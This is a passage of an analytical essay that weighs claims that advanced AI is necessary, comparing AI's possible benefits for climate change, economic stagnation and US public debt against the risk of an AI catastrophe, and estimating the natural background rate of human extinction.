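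Anyone who warned in 1969 that the Soviets would exploit American restraint was therefore right. The risk was visible in the treaty, which provided for no routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. The West got its first detailed inside account of Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain.

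This mainly exposed the United States to a risk whose size it didn't know, since there is no known Soviet biological attack on the country. For close to twenty years, Americans planned their defenses against a program much larger than they realized, which could have ended very badly.

It is much harder to show that keeping the American weapons would have reduced the risk. American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. At most it would have added a threat of retaliation, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons for that purpose. So the claim that America had to keep its biological weapons because the Soviets would keep theirs passes question 1 but fails questions 2 and 3.

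The weapons Nixon renounced were also the ones with the least military utility, as Susan Wright points out, and he kept the option to use herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. A country that gave up something more useful would lose more if its rival cheated. The case is therefore weak evidence that the United States could safely stop building advanced AI while China carried on.

American intelligence overestimated the German atomic bomb program and the Soviet missile force, but it underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program. Discounting every alarm about a rival would have corrected the error about missiles but made the one about biological weapons worse. The Soviets wanted to appear strong in missiles and to appear to have no biological weapons program. Only the first pretense was easy to check, because a satellite can photograph an ICBM launcher, while a weapons laboratory may look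 just like a vaccine factory from above.

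## The claim that climate change cannot be stopped without advanced AI

Hassabis and Schmidt both start from governments' failure to cut emissions together. The strongest version of their argument runs as follows. Stopping global warming requires nearly 200 countries to cooperate, and each of them gains by letting the others pay. Thirty years of negotiations have not solved that problem. A technology that made clean energy cheaper than coal would spread without much cooperation, because people would buy it to save money. AI could find such technologies sooner than human researchers, so it is the most realistic hope.

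The record supports much of this. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' climate pledges with the emissions cuts their shared goals require. Its *Emissions Gap Report* of October 2026, whose summary Desdemona Despair (2026) reproduces, puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. (This total converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. If every country met its latest pledge, emissions would still fall by only 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the best remaining path to the 1.5°C goal requires a cut of 45%.

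But cooperation has made some progress. The warming projected for 2100 under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to about 2.6°C ten years later, according to Climate Action Tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025). Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. Hassabis could point out that technology deserves part of the credit, since solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. That growth, however, happened without transformative AI and with a great deal of help from government subsidies.

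### How much warming to expect, and how bad it would be

Schmidt was right that the world is on course to miss its climate goals. UNEP expects warming to reach 2.8°C this century if current policies continue, and 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges and keep up similar efforts afterward. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) explains that both figures are higher than the previous year's, partly because the United States has left the Paris climate agreement and partly because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways*, updated in November 2026, gives similar figures of 2.7°C and 2.6°C, but only 2.1°C if countries also meet their binding long-term targets.

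It is harder to say whether that amounts to a catastrophe. Economists often estimate the damage with DICE, a model of how economic growth causes warming and how warming then reduces output. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses the 2023 version. In that model, with weak climate policy, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 causes $84 of present and future harm. At that rate, the 58.4 billion tonnes emitted that year would do about $4.9 trillion of damage.

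Some projections are much worse. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) projects that output per person in 2100 will be about 35% lower than it would have been without further warming, even if warming stays near 2°C. The projections differ mainly because some economists think warming lowers output once, while others think it slows growth every year, so the losses compound.

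The best-known high estimate put the loss at 19% of income by 2049. It came from researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who retracted their study in December 2025 after other researchers found serious problems with it. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that an amended version showed smaller losses. The retraction removes one reason to believe the high estimates, but it doesn't show that the low ones are right.

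Even under the high estimates, the world would keep growing richer. If income per person rose by 1.8% a year until 2100, it would reach 3.8 times today's level. A 35% loss would reduce that to 2.5 times. The average person would still be better off than now, although a farmer in Bangladesh might not be.

These methods also rely heavily on past experience, so they are least reliable for events with no recent precedent, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or a major ocean current. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that such unlikely extremes could account for most of the expected cost of climate change. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had studied warming above 3°C far too little given its likelihood. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Thermometer* gives a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more by 2100 if countries meet only their 2030 and 2035 targets. The case for calling climate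 change a catastrophe depends mostly on that 10% chance, and even with that much warming, few researchers expect human extinction.

### What AI could cut by 2035

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *AI and climate change* that widespread adoption of existing AI applications would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is about 4% of what the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024. The applications include better control of heating and cooling, which can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving, which can save vehicles 5–10%.

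The agency also warned that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that without it the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Companies lack data, digital equipment and skilled staff, and regulations hinder adoption. Savings could also disappear if people respond by using more energy, for example by switching from trains and buses to self-driving cars.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated a larger emissions cut of 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They studied power, meat and dairy, and cars, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. They rated each low-carbon product on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, then judged how far AI would improve those ratings by 2035. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They used the curves of similar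 past products to convert each rating into a market share. They measured the cuts against a future in which countries keep the pledges they have announced.

In the power sector, AI would save 1.8 billion tonnes, mainly by helping grids use up to 20% more of the potential output of solar panels and wind turbines. Savings from cars would be 0.5–0.6 billion tonnes, mostly through shared vehicles. Savings from food would be between 0.9 and 3.0 billion tonnes, which explains nearly all of the range in the total. To reach the top of that range, substitutes for meat and dairy would need 27–50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8–14% without AI. More than half of the upper total of 5.4 billion tonnes therefore depends on people changing what they eat within about a decade. Systemiq, a company that employs six of the eight authors, holds the underlying data but has not published it, so outsiders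 can't easily check the ratings.

UNEP estimates that even if countries fully delivered their pledges, including those that depend on foreign finance, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes too high to keep warming below 2°C and 16 billion tonnes too high to follow the best remaining 1.5°C path. On that path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Estimate for 2035 | What it covers | Cut (billion tonnes) | Share of the 6 billion gap | Share of the 16 billion gap |
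|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Carbon dioxide from energy use in industry, transport and buildings | 1.4 | 23% | 9% |
| Stern and colleagues, low | All greenhouse gases from power, meat and dairy, and cars | 3.2 | 53% | 20% |
| Stern and colleagues, high | The same | 5.4 | 90% | 34% |
| Stern and colleagues, low, minus their highest figure for data centers | The same, with emissions from all data centers | 1.6 | 27% | 10% |

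These shares are rough because UNEP's gaps cover all greenhouse gases and sectors, while the two estimates do not. The estimates also can't be added together, since both include savings from road vehicles. Stern and colleagues left out some sectors where AI might bring further savings, as well as any extra consumption that greater efficiency might encourage.

The table also presents a favorable case for AI, because its figures assume that governments keep their promises. If emissions stayed at their 2025 level, the gaps would be about 14 billion and 26 billion tonnes. Even by the highest estimate, AI would close less than 40% of the smaller gap. So AI comes close to meeting the 2°C goal only if the collective action that Hassabis and Schmidt have given up on mostly succeeds.

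Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the total cut over many years matters more than the cut in any one year. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. If the IEA's cut of 1.4 billion tonnes a year continued from 2035 to 2100, it would prevent about 90 billion tonnes of emissions, or a little less than 0.05°C of warming.

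### Slow uptake and fast-growing data centers

A year after its first estimate, the IEA found that energy companies were still making little use of AI. The companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. AI systems also need electricity data to improve a grid, and only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that make this data open. Without these barriers, well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. But the agency also calculated that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in the same year, which might cancel the entire saving.

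Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or roughly 3% of the world's total. It expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035. Stern and colleagues gave a range of 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes, partly because they assumed that the power supply would get no cleaner after 2022.

The IEA's figures partly support Schmidt, who said he would rather bet on AI than constrain it. His critics tend to miss that shutting every data center in 2035 would do very little to close UNEP's emissions gaps, because the 350 million tonnes avoided would be only 0.6% of today's greenhouse gas emissions. Local residents have other reasons to oppose data centers, including the price of electricity.

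The evidence for AI's climate benefits is weaker than the publicity suggests. In *The AI climate hoax*, the independent analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 prominent claims that AI helps the climate, made by companies such as Google and Microsoft and by institutions including the IEA, and recorded the type of AI and the evidence cited for each. According to Stand.earth's *The AI Climate Hoax*, 26% of the claims cited published academic research, 36% cited nothing, and the rest relied on weaker sources, such as corporate websites. CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* reports that he found no case in which a consumer product such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

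Campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth U.S. commissioned and published the review. Their interest is opposite to Schmidt's, so their work needs the same checking. The headline figure, that 74% of the claims are "unproven", counts every claim that didn't cite an academic paper. It may therefore include claims backed by a company's accurate measurements and leave out claims that rest on a mistaken paper. Joshi also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions, so a small saving in packaging has the same weight as a large one on a national grid. His review gives good reason to distrust the advertising, but it can't show how much AI reduces emissions.

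Joshi found that most of the claimed benefits came from older, smaller kinds of machine learning. The same is true of the larger estimates. The IEA counted only existing applications, and Stern and colleagues considered AI "in its current format". Narrow AI can do nearly everything on their lists, such as forecasting the wind or finding proteins that taste like cheese. In the formula for break-even risk, these savings therefore count toward *a*, the share of the danger that the best alternative would remove. They support funding narrow AI tools, as Marcus proposed in his reply to Schmidt.

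One good argument for more general systems is that if energy companies lack people with digital skills, an AI that could do this work might help them adopt the narrow tools much faster. That would require capable AI agents, but not necessarily a system that transforms the whole economy, and companies would still need access to the data.

### Could a breakthrough close the gap?

Hassabis can fairly reply that these figures measure very little of what he hopes for. He told Perrigo that if AI helped to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy should cost "basically zero". The IEA left out breakthrough discoveries. Stern and colleagues counted cheaper batteries for electric cars, but estimated that these and better-placed charging stations would together save only 0.2 billion tonnes a year. They also cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by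 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. But those technologies already exist in some form, and much of the remaining work is to make them cheap and build them.

Fusion shows how long that can take. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) calculates that about 10,000 large plants would be needed to supply 20% of the energy the world uses today. It describes a path on which about ten commercial plants are running by 2050 and the number grows tenfold every decade, reaching 10,000 in 2080. Even this may be optimistic, since according to *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), an analysis of cost forecasts, it is unlikely that any fusion plants will operate in the next few decades.

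Transformative AI might do far better. Suppose it brought the first ten plants forward to 2035 and doubled the pace of growth, to tenfold every five years. Fusion would then supply a fifth of today's energy in 2050, which is roughly when carbon dioxide emissions have to reach net zero on UNEP's best remaining path. The industry would have to grow by 58% a year for fifteen years. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) notes that supply chains, permits and finance would probably limit construction even if fusion were cheap. Robots could build plants faster than people do, but the plants would still need planning permission.

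Better batteries and solar materials are more promising, because manufacturers might be able to make them in existing factories. DeepMind's GNoME, a narrow system, has predicted more than two million crystal structures that could include useful materials. Chemists still have to make these materials, find the few that work and learn to produce them cheaply. Hassabis's argument is strongest here, because once chemists have done this, a cheaper battery would spread largely by itself, as solar panels have.

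Some of the work can't spread that way. UNEP estimates that bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Cheap energy would lower the cost of removal, but hardly anyone would buy the service unless governments paid for it or required it. Governments would also have to decide what happens to existing coal plants, which their owners can keep running for little more than the price of fuel. So if politics is as stuck as Schmidt and Hassabis believe, a breakthrough would solve only part of the problem.

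### Faster growth could mean more warming

Transformative AI would also make the economy grow faster, and a larger economy tends to use more energy. Ye and colleagues added AI to the DICE model in two versions. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as computers and the internet did, and adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100. In the second, its effects are on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which matches the definition of transformative AI. In this second version, income per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. Annual emissions reach 111 billion tonnes instead of 62 billion, and warming reaches 4.2°C, about 0.8°C more than without AI.

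Both versions already include some savings from AI. To offset the extra emissions in the Industrial Revolution version, AI would have to cut emissions per dollar of output by about 90%, which Ye and colleagues consider unlikely. Hassabis might answer that nearly free clean energy would do that, and their model doesn't represent the energy industry in enough detail to rule this out. Ye and colleagues also assume very weak climate policy, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises to only about $43 by 2100.

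Replacing the weak policy with the carbon tax that maximizes welfare in the model reduces the climate losses caused by transformative AI from the equivalent of 23% of consumption to about 1%. Climate policy therefore still matters a great deal in a world with transformative AI. But even under the weak policy, the extra warming cancels only about a quarter of AI's economic gains, so people are richer despite the hotter climate. This result is consistent with the argument that AI would be beneficial overall, but not with the claim that it would stop climate change.

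### The AI risk that climate change could justify

The probability of warming of 3.5°C or more is 10% if countries meet only their 2030 and 2035 targets. Suppose this warming counts as the catastrophe and transformative AI would halve its probability. As in the earlier worked example, the break-even risk is then 5.3%, or 0.5% if the AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the warming.

One alternative is for governments to meet their binding long-term targets. The warming that Climate Action Tracker gives a 10% chance of being reached would then drop from 3.5°C to 2.9°C, so the chance of reaching 3.5°C would be well below 10%. Suppose meeting the targets would remove 80% of the danger but has only a one-in-four chance of happening. Then a is 20%, and the break-even risk falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. AI's contribution needs a similar discount for the chance that people don't adopt what it invents.

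Even if transformative AI ended all carbon dioxide emissions on the day it arrived, waiting five years for a safer version would add only about 0.1°C of warming at the current rate of emissions.

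## The claim that economies will stall or go bankrupt without advanced AI

Two necessity arguments concern the economy. One is that growth will stop without AI because the world will run short of people to find new ideas. The other is Musk's claim that the US government will go bankrupt unless AI and robots make the economy grow much faster. Economists have modeled both problems, so readers can check the claims against their results.

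### Why growth needs more and more researchers

Any number of people can use an idea at once, while only one worker can use a given lathe at a time. After somebody invents a better battery, any battery factory can make it. Most economists who study long-run growth therefore trace it to new ideas, and so to the people who look for them.

Researchers make less progress for their effort than they used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced across a range of industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

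Falling research productivity does not stop growth by itself. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. Growth is at risk if the number of researchers can't keep rising, and *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) models what happens if that number falls.

In the simplest version of his model, everyone has some chance of finding a new idea, and

growth rate of knowledge = α × N / A³,

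where N is the population, A is the stock of knowledge (measured by output per person) and α is a constant. The exponent of 3 comes from the estimates of Bloom and colleagues. It means that each time knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate.

Now suppose the population shrinks by a constant percentage, η, every year. There are fewer people to find ideas, and each idea found makes the next one harder to find. Growth falls toward zero quickly enough that incomes approach a ceiling. If incomes are growing at rate g when the decline begins, the ceiling is (1 + 3g/η)^(1/3) times their starting level. With g and η both at 1%, that is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. A second set of estimates gives about 1.9. Incomes would end up 60–90% higher and stay there while the population dwindled, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

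The assumption of a shrinking population is reasonable. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, but in the United Nations figures that Jones uses, high-income countries average 1.7. *Depopulation and longtermism*, a chapter drawn from the book *After the Spike*, argues that nobody should expect birth rates to return to two automatically.

### Thiel's stall and MacAskill's

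The philosopher William MacAskill builds on Jones's work in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asks readers to imagine that all the world's new technology came from Switzerland. He thinks progress would be very slow, and that with a shrinking population and harder problems, "the entire world will be in the position of Switzerland" (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). He worries mainly that a long stall would prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization he co-founded, that the human labor available for research is limited, and that if AI did the work instead, people now alive might see the equivalent of thousands of years of technological progress.

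MacAskill's argument becomes a full necessity claim in *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their time and money. The post argues that "a future without advanced AI is one of perpetual technological stagnation".

Thiel thinks the stall began around 1970, and he told Douthat that without AI, "there's just nothing going on" (quoted by Complex). But according to The Nation (2025), he supported Trump in 2016 as a gamble on a radical shake-up, without which he believed stagnation would continue. If politics could restart growth, AI isn't the only possible remedy.

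### When the stall would come, and how bad it would be

Jones writes that knowledge would take 85–133 years to get halfway to its final level. His formula gives those times if the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, but about 50–75 years at the 1% he uses for the income figures. Both periods begin only when the population of the countries that produce new ideas starts to fall, and growth then slows gradually. With a 1% annual decline, incomes would still be growing by about 0.3% a year after half a century.

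Growth could also stall sooner because some of its sources are temporary. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a blog post by the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, highlights Jones's calculation that such sources produced 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s. They include longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can increase forever. If all of them ran out, growth would drop to 0.3% a year even with a growing population. This is the best evidence for a stall within a few decades, although nobody knows when these sources will run out.

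Jones describes his results as "not a forecast". The philosopher Schliesser complains that MacAskill pays too little attention to the difference between a model's results and a forecast, and argues that small errors in a growth model become large over centuries.

Even if the model is right, nobody in it becomes poorer unless, as Jones notes, people gradually lose knowledge. Thiel would reply that institutions built on the expectation of growth can't survive without it. Japan is a partial test. Its economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and its population has been falling for more than fifteen years, but it remains rich, orderly and democratic. But Japan could sell its products to a growing world, which wouldn't be possible if every country stalled together.

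On the impersonal view, the greater loss in Jones's model is the billions of people who are never born. AI could supply the missing ideas, but it wouldn't by itself lead to more births.

### Other sources of ideas

Jones also asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. Schliesser similarly suggests that educating much of the world to Swiss standards would produce many more such researchers. According to the formula, if a world with a shrinking population doubled its research effort at the start, incomes would level off at 91% above their starting level instead of 59%. With a tenfold increase, they would level off at about three times their starting level. These gains are large, but growth still ends in both cases because the number of researchers keeps shrinking.

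Higher birth rates could prevent the stall. Jones finds that population and incomes both grow without limit if a society switches early enough to the policy that is best for its people, but that even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet if the society waits too long. This deadline is for policies that affect births, however, and it is generations away.

AI researchers would have a great advantage over human ones because companies can copy them. If their number kept growing, the stock of ideas could keep growing too, and Jones names AI as one way to avoid stagnation, along with an end to death from natural causes and the gradual spread of groups that have many children. So the stagnation argument is fairly strong as a claim about the next few centuries. It gives people a reason to want AI that can do research eventually, but very little reason to accept extra danger to have it ten years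 sooner.

### What AI is doing to productivity

*Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026) reports a June 2026 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. The study used companies' revenues and employment to estimate that AI is adding 1.8% to labor productivity in 2026, and more than 2% in finance and high-skill services. US productivity growth from all sources averaged 1.8% a year over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

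If AI is adding that much across the whole economy, and continues to, growth has roughly doubled unless other sources of growth have weakened. Revenue per worker is an imperfect guide, though, because a company that adopts AI may take sales from one that doesn't. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, is far more cautious. It assumes that over the next decade AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment.

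History gives some support to the caution. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) cite Jones's finding that successive major technologies over the past century and a half have not much changed the growth rate of output per person. Even the technology boom of 1995–2005 raised productivity growth only about one percentage point a year above its long-run trend, according to Reason (2026).

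### What "bankrupt" would mean

Musk's claim about the debt depends on AI and robots being built before bankruptcy. "We just need enough time to build the AI and robots," he said in the interview that Fortune reported.

The United States is unlikely to go bankrupt the way a company does, because it borrows in dollars and its central bank can create dollars to buy its bonds. The more realistic dangers are high inflation or a sudden rise in interest rates that forces Congress to make harsh cuts. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, describes six types of fiscal crisis. It considers some form of crisis "almost inevitable" if policy doesn't change, but thinks it's impossible to know when.

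The debt reached $39.5 trillion by July 2026. That total includes money the government owes to its own trust funds, so economists usually look at the debt held by the public, which the CBO projects will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Musk is therefore right that the present course is unsustainable, though "1000%" overstates what anyone knows about the outcome.

### How growth changes a debt ratio

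Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 and a debt of $100. It pays 3.5% interest and borrows another $3 a year to cover the gap between taxes and its other spending. These figures are close to those of the United States. After a year, the debt is $106.50. If GDP has grown by 4%, to $104, the debt is 102.4% of GDP. If GDP has grown by 5%, the debt is 101.4% of GDP.

But faster growth usually raises interest rates, because companies want to borrow more to invest. If the rate rises to 4.5%, the debt after a year is $107.50. That is again 102.4% of a GDP of $105, so the extra growth has not improved the debt ratio. In practice, the government pays the higher rate only as old bonds come due, which delays the cost by some years.

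Growth can still help if taxes rise with GDP and spending doesn't. Dynan and colleagues estimated this effect for the United States. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16% higher than it would have been, and the debt is lower by 39% of GDP. Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue, and 7 come from the combined effect of a larger GDP and higher interest rates. The other 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy.

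Social Security, the public pension system, is one example. The law ties a new retiree's pension to wages, but after that the pension rises only with prices, so retirees fall further behind workers in a boom. Dynan and colleagues also assume that spending on defense, roads and research grows only with inflation for the first ten years. They warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because in the past Congress has kept taxes and much of its spending roughly stable as shares of GDP.

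Musk turns to AI because he thinks Congress can't restrain spending, but in this scenario AI reduces the debt mainly if Congress lets spending fall behind.

### What an AI boom would do to the deficit

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*) start with a more optimistic case, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity. They find it would cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to about 2% by 2036. Bove (2026, *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion a year by then. Taxes would more than cover all government spending except interest. Part of the saving would come from health care, where administration accounts for a quarter of spending.

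An AI boom would differ from an ordinary one in ways that cost the government money. Harris and colleagues estimate five effects:

- **Longer lives.** Better medicine could mean 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, all drawing pensions and health benefits.
- **Fewer workers.** Labor force participation could fall by 3%, or about 6 million people, who would pay less tax and need more support.
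- **Profits instead of wages.** The government taxes profits and capital gains more lightly than pay. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% for corporate profits and 23.8% for long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).
- **Higher interest rates.** These would add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
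- **An arms race.** Military spending could rise by more than $350 billion over ten years.

Pringle reports that these effects together would cancel between half and two-thirds of the saving. The deficit would then be roughly 4–5% of GDP. The interest and defense figures are small compared with the $1.1 trillion or more in lost savings, so most of the loss must come from the changes in lifespans, jobs and the tax base. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against deficits, helped pay for the research, which is a reason to examine the size of the offsets closely.

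The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, also found that the result depends on what happens to workers. It assumed that productivity would grow 2.5% a year for five years. If everyone displaced by AI finds other work, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%, and the debt stays about where it is now. If many people leave the labor force and the government gives each of them $5,500 a year, about the value of current unemployment benefits, the debt reaches 108% of GDP. If it gives each of them $42,000 a year, the average value of retirement benefits, the debt reaches 112%.

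| Scenario | Added growth | Year | Without the AI boom | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, ordinary productivity boom | Once in a generation | 2036 | Deficit about 6% of GDP | Deficit about 2% |
| The same, with the five offsets | The same | 2036 | Deficit about 6% | Deficit roughly 4–5% |
| Yale, full employment | Productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years | 2035 | Debt 118% of GDP | Debt 100% |
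| Yale, job losses and generous support | The same | 2035 | Debt 118% | Debt 112% |
| Dynan and colleagues, everyone gains in proportion | 0.5 points a year | 2056 | Debt 175% | Debt 136% |
| The same, only the richest fifth gain | 0.5 points a year | 2056 | Debt 175% | Debt 126% |
| The same, only rich owners of capital gain | 1 point a year | 2056 | Debt 175% | Debt 126% |
| The same, rich workers and owners gain | 1 point a year | 2056 | Debt 175% | Debt 81% |

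The results look further apart than they are, because a deficit is one year's borrowing, while debt accumulates over many years. The models also cover different periods and assume booms of different sizes. Harris and colleagues include health care savings that Dynan and colleagues don't model, and they count longer lives and military spending as costs.

Who receives the income matters as much as how much there is. In the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, inequality reduces the debt because the richest fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for the average household. But if the gains go entirely to capital, the estimated tax rate is only 15%, and twice the growth produces no further improvement. In a separate Yale analysis, which also assumes that workers' share of income falls, rapid growth adds $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a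 tenth of the deficit the CBO expects that year.

Contrary to Musk's argument, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner projects that faster productivity growth would raise the deficit to 7.9% of GDP, rather than 7.2%, because of higher interest rates and health costs. That estimate is an outlier. AI would help in the other models, but debt holds steady or falls as a share of GDP only in the most favorable scenarios.

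### Musk's best reply

Musk could answer that all these models are about the wrong kind of AI. Even the fastest growth that Dynan and colleagues consider leaves GDP only 35% higher after thirty years, while robots that could do almost any job might raise it that much in five.

He has a good case on the arithmetic. Suppose AI made GDP 40% larger than it would otherwise have been, and all the extra income went to capital taxed at 15%. Revenue would rise by 6% of the original GDP, enough to eliminate today's deficit without Congress passing a tax increase. GDP would reach that level in less than five years if it grew by 10% a year instead of 2%.

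However, it would require Congress not to spend the money. Robots that can do almost any job would put far more people out of work than these models assume. If a third of America's 170 million workers lost their jobs and the government paid each of them $42,000 a year, the annual cost would be $2.4 trillion, more than the deficit projected for 2030. The government could afford this in a much larger economy, especially if it taxed capital more heavily, but it would have to pass those taxes over the objections of the robots' owners.

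Musk also expects AI and robots to produce goods faster than the money supply can grow, which would make prices fall and undermine his own remedy for the debt. Debts are fixed in dollars, so the debt ratio depends on GDP in dollars. If output rose by 10% a year while prices fell by 5 or 6%, GDP in dollars would grow by about 4%, much as it does now. The Federal Reserve could prevent this by creating more money, but growth in output alone wouldn't shrink the debt relative to GDP.

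Transformative AI could therefore solve the debt problem if Congress and the Federal Reserve handled the boom sensibly. Musk might say that sharing out new wealth is easier than cutting budgets, and he would probably be right. His claim that nothing else would work still has to be assessed.

### What "only" leaves out

In the example of the country with a $100 debt, the ratio stops rising if the government cuts its borrowing for things other than interest from $3 a year to 50 cents. That change is 2.5% of GDP, or about $800 billion a year in today's American economy, the same size as the improvement in Yale's best scenario. Congress could do as much by raising taxes, cutting benefits or combining the two, which is what budget experts recommend, according to Bove.

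This would be painful and unpopular, but the country has done something similar. Congress raised taxes and limited spending in 1990 and again in 1993, and the technology boom then lifted revenue by about 2.2% of GDP. By 1998 the budget was in surplus. The surplus didn't last, partly because the boom ended and Congress cut taxes. The episode supports Musk's low opinion of politicians, but it also shows that they can sometimes act. They may have less choice about acting in future if bond investors become frightened.

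The boom of the 1990s happened without transformative AI, and another boom of that size could too. The productivity gains in most of these models could come from AI that is well short of replacing human workers. In the formula for break-even risk, those gains should be counted with taxes and spending cuts as part of the alternative to building transformative AI.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a severe fiscal crisis, and that transformative AI would cut that chance by 80% while the alternatives would cut it by 40%. If an AI catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the crisis, the break-even risk of catastrophe from building the AI is 0.2%. Countries usually recover from fiscal crises within a decade or two, so a factor of a hundred is far too low for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

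## The claim that advanced AI is needed against pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes

The arguments about climate and debt were weakened because an AI catastrophe could be worse than the problem AI was meant to solve. Countries recover from fiscal crises, for example, whereas extinction is permanent. This objection mostly disappears if the problem is itself a danger of extinction, because an AI catastrophe would be no worse.

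Bostrom makes the broadest version of this argument. He argues that a world without superintelligence faces a continuing risk of extinction that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies appear. An aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and foresee the effects of large decisions. Unlike a vaccine or an arms treaty, which addresses a specific threat, a system far better than people at science and strategy might help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

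### Natural dangers give little reason to hurry

The best-supported estimate concerns natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, base it on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If a species faces the same small risk μ every year, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one in ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01% a century. The method covers every natural danger our ancestors faced, including any that scientists haven't discovered.

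One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so a long history might just be luck. But if the risk were high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have developed it unusually early, and would look back on a short history. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried, correcting for survivorship raises the limit by less than a factor of two. The limit fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years, which they find implausible. A better objection, from the risk researcher Seth Baum, is that modern civilization is fragile in ways that bands of early humans were not (cited in *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

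If the 0.01% estimate is roughly right, waiting a century for safer AI would add very little risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, so the case for hurrying has to rest on dangers that people create.

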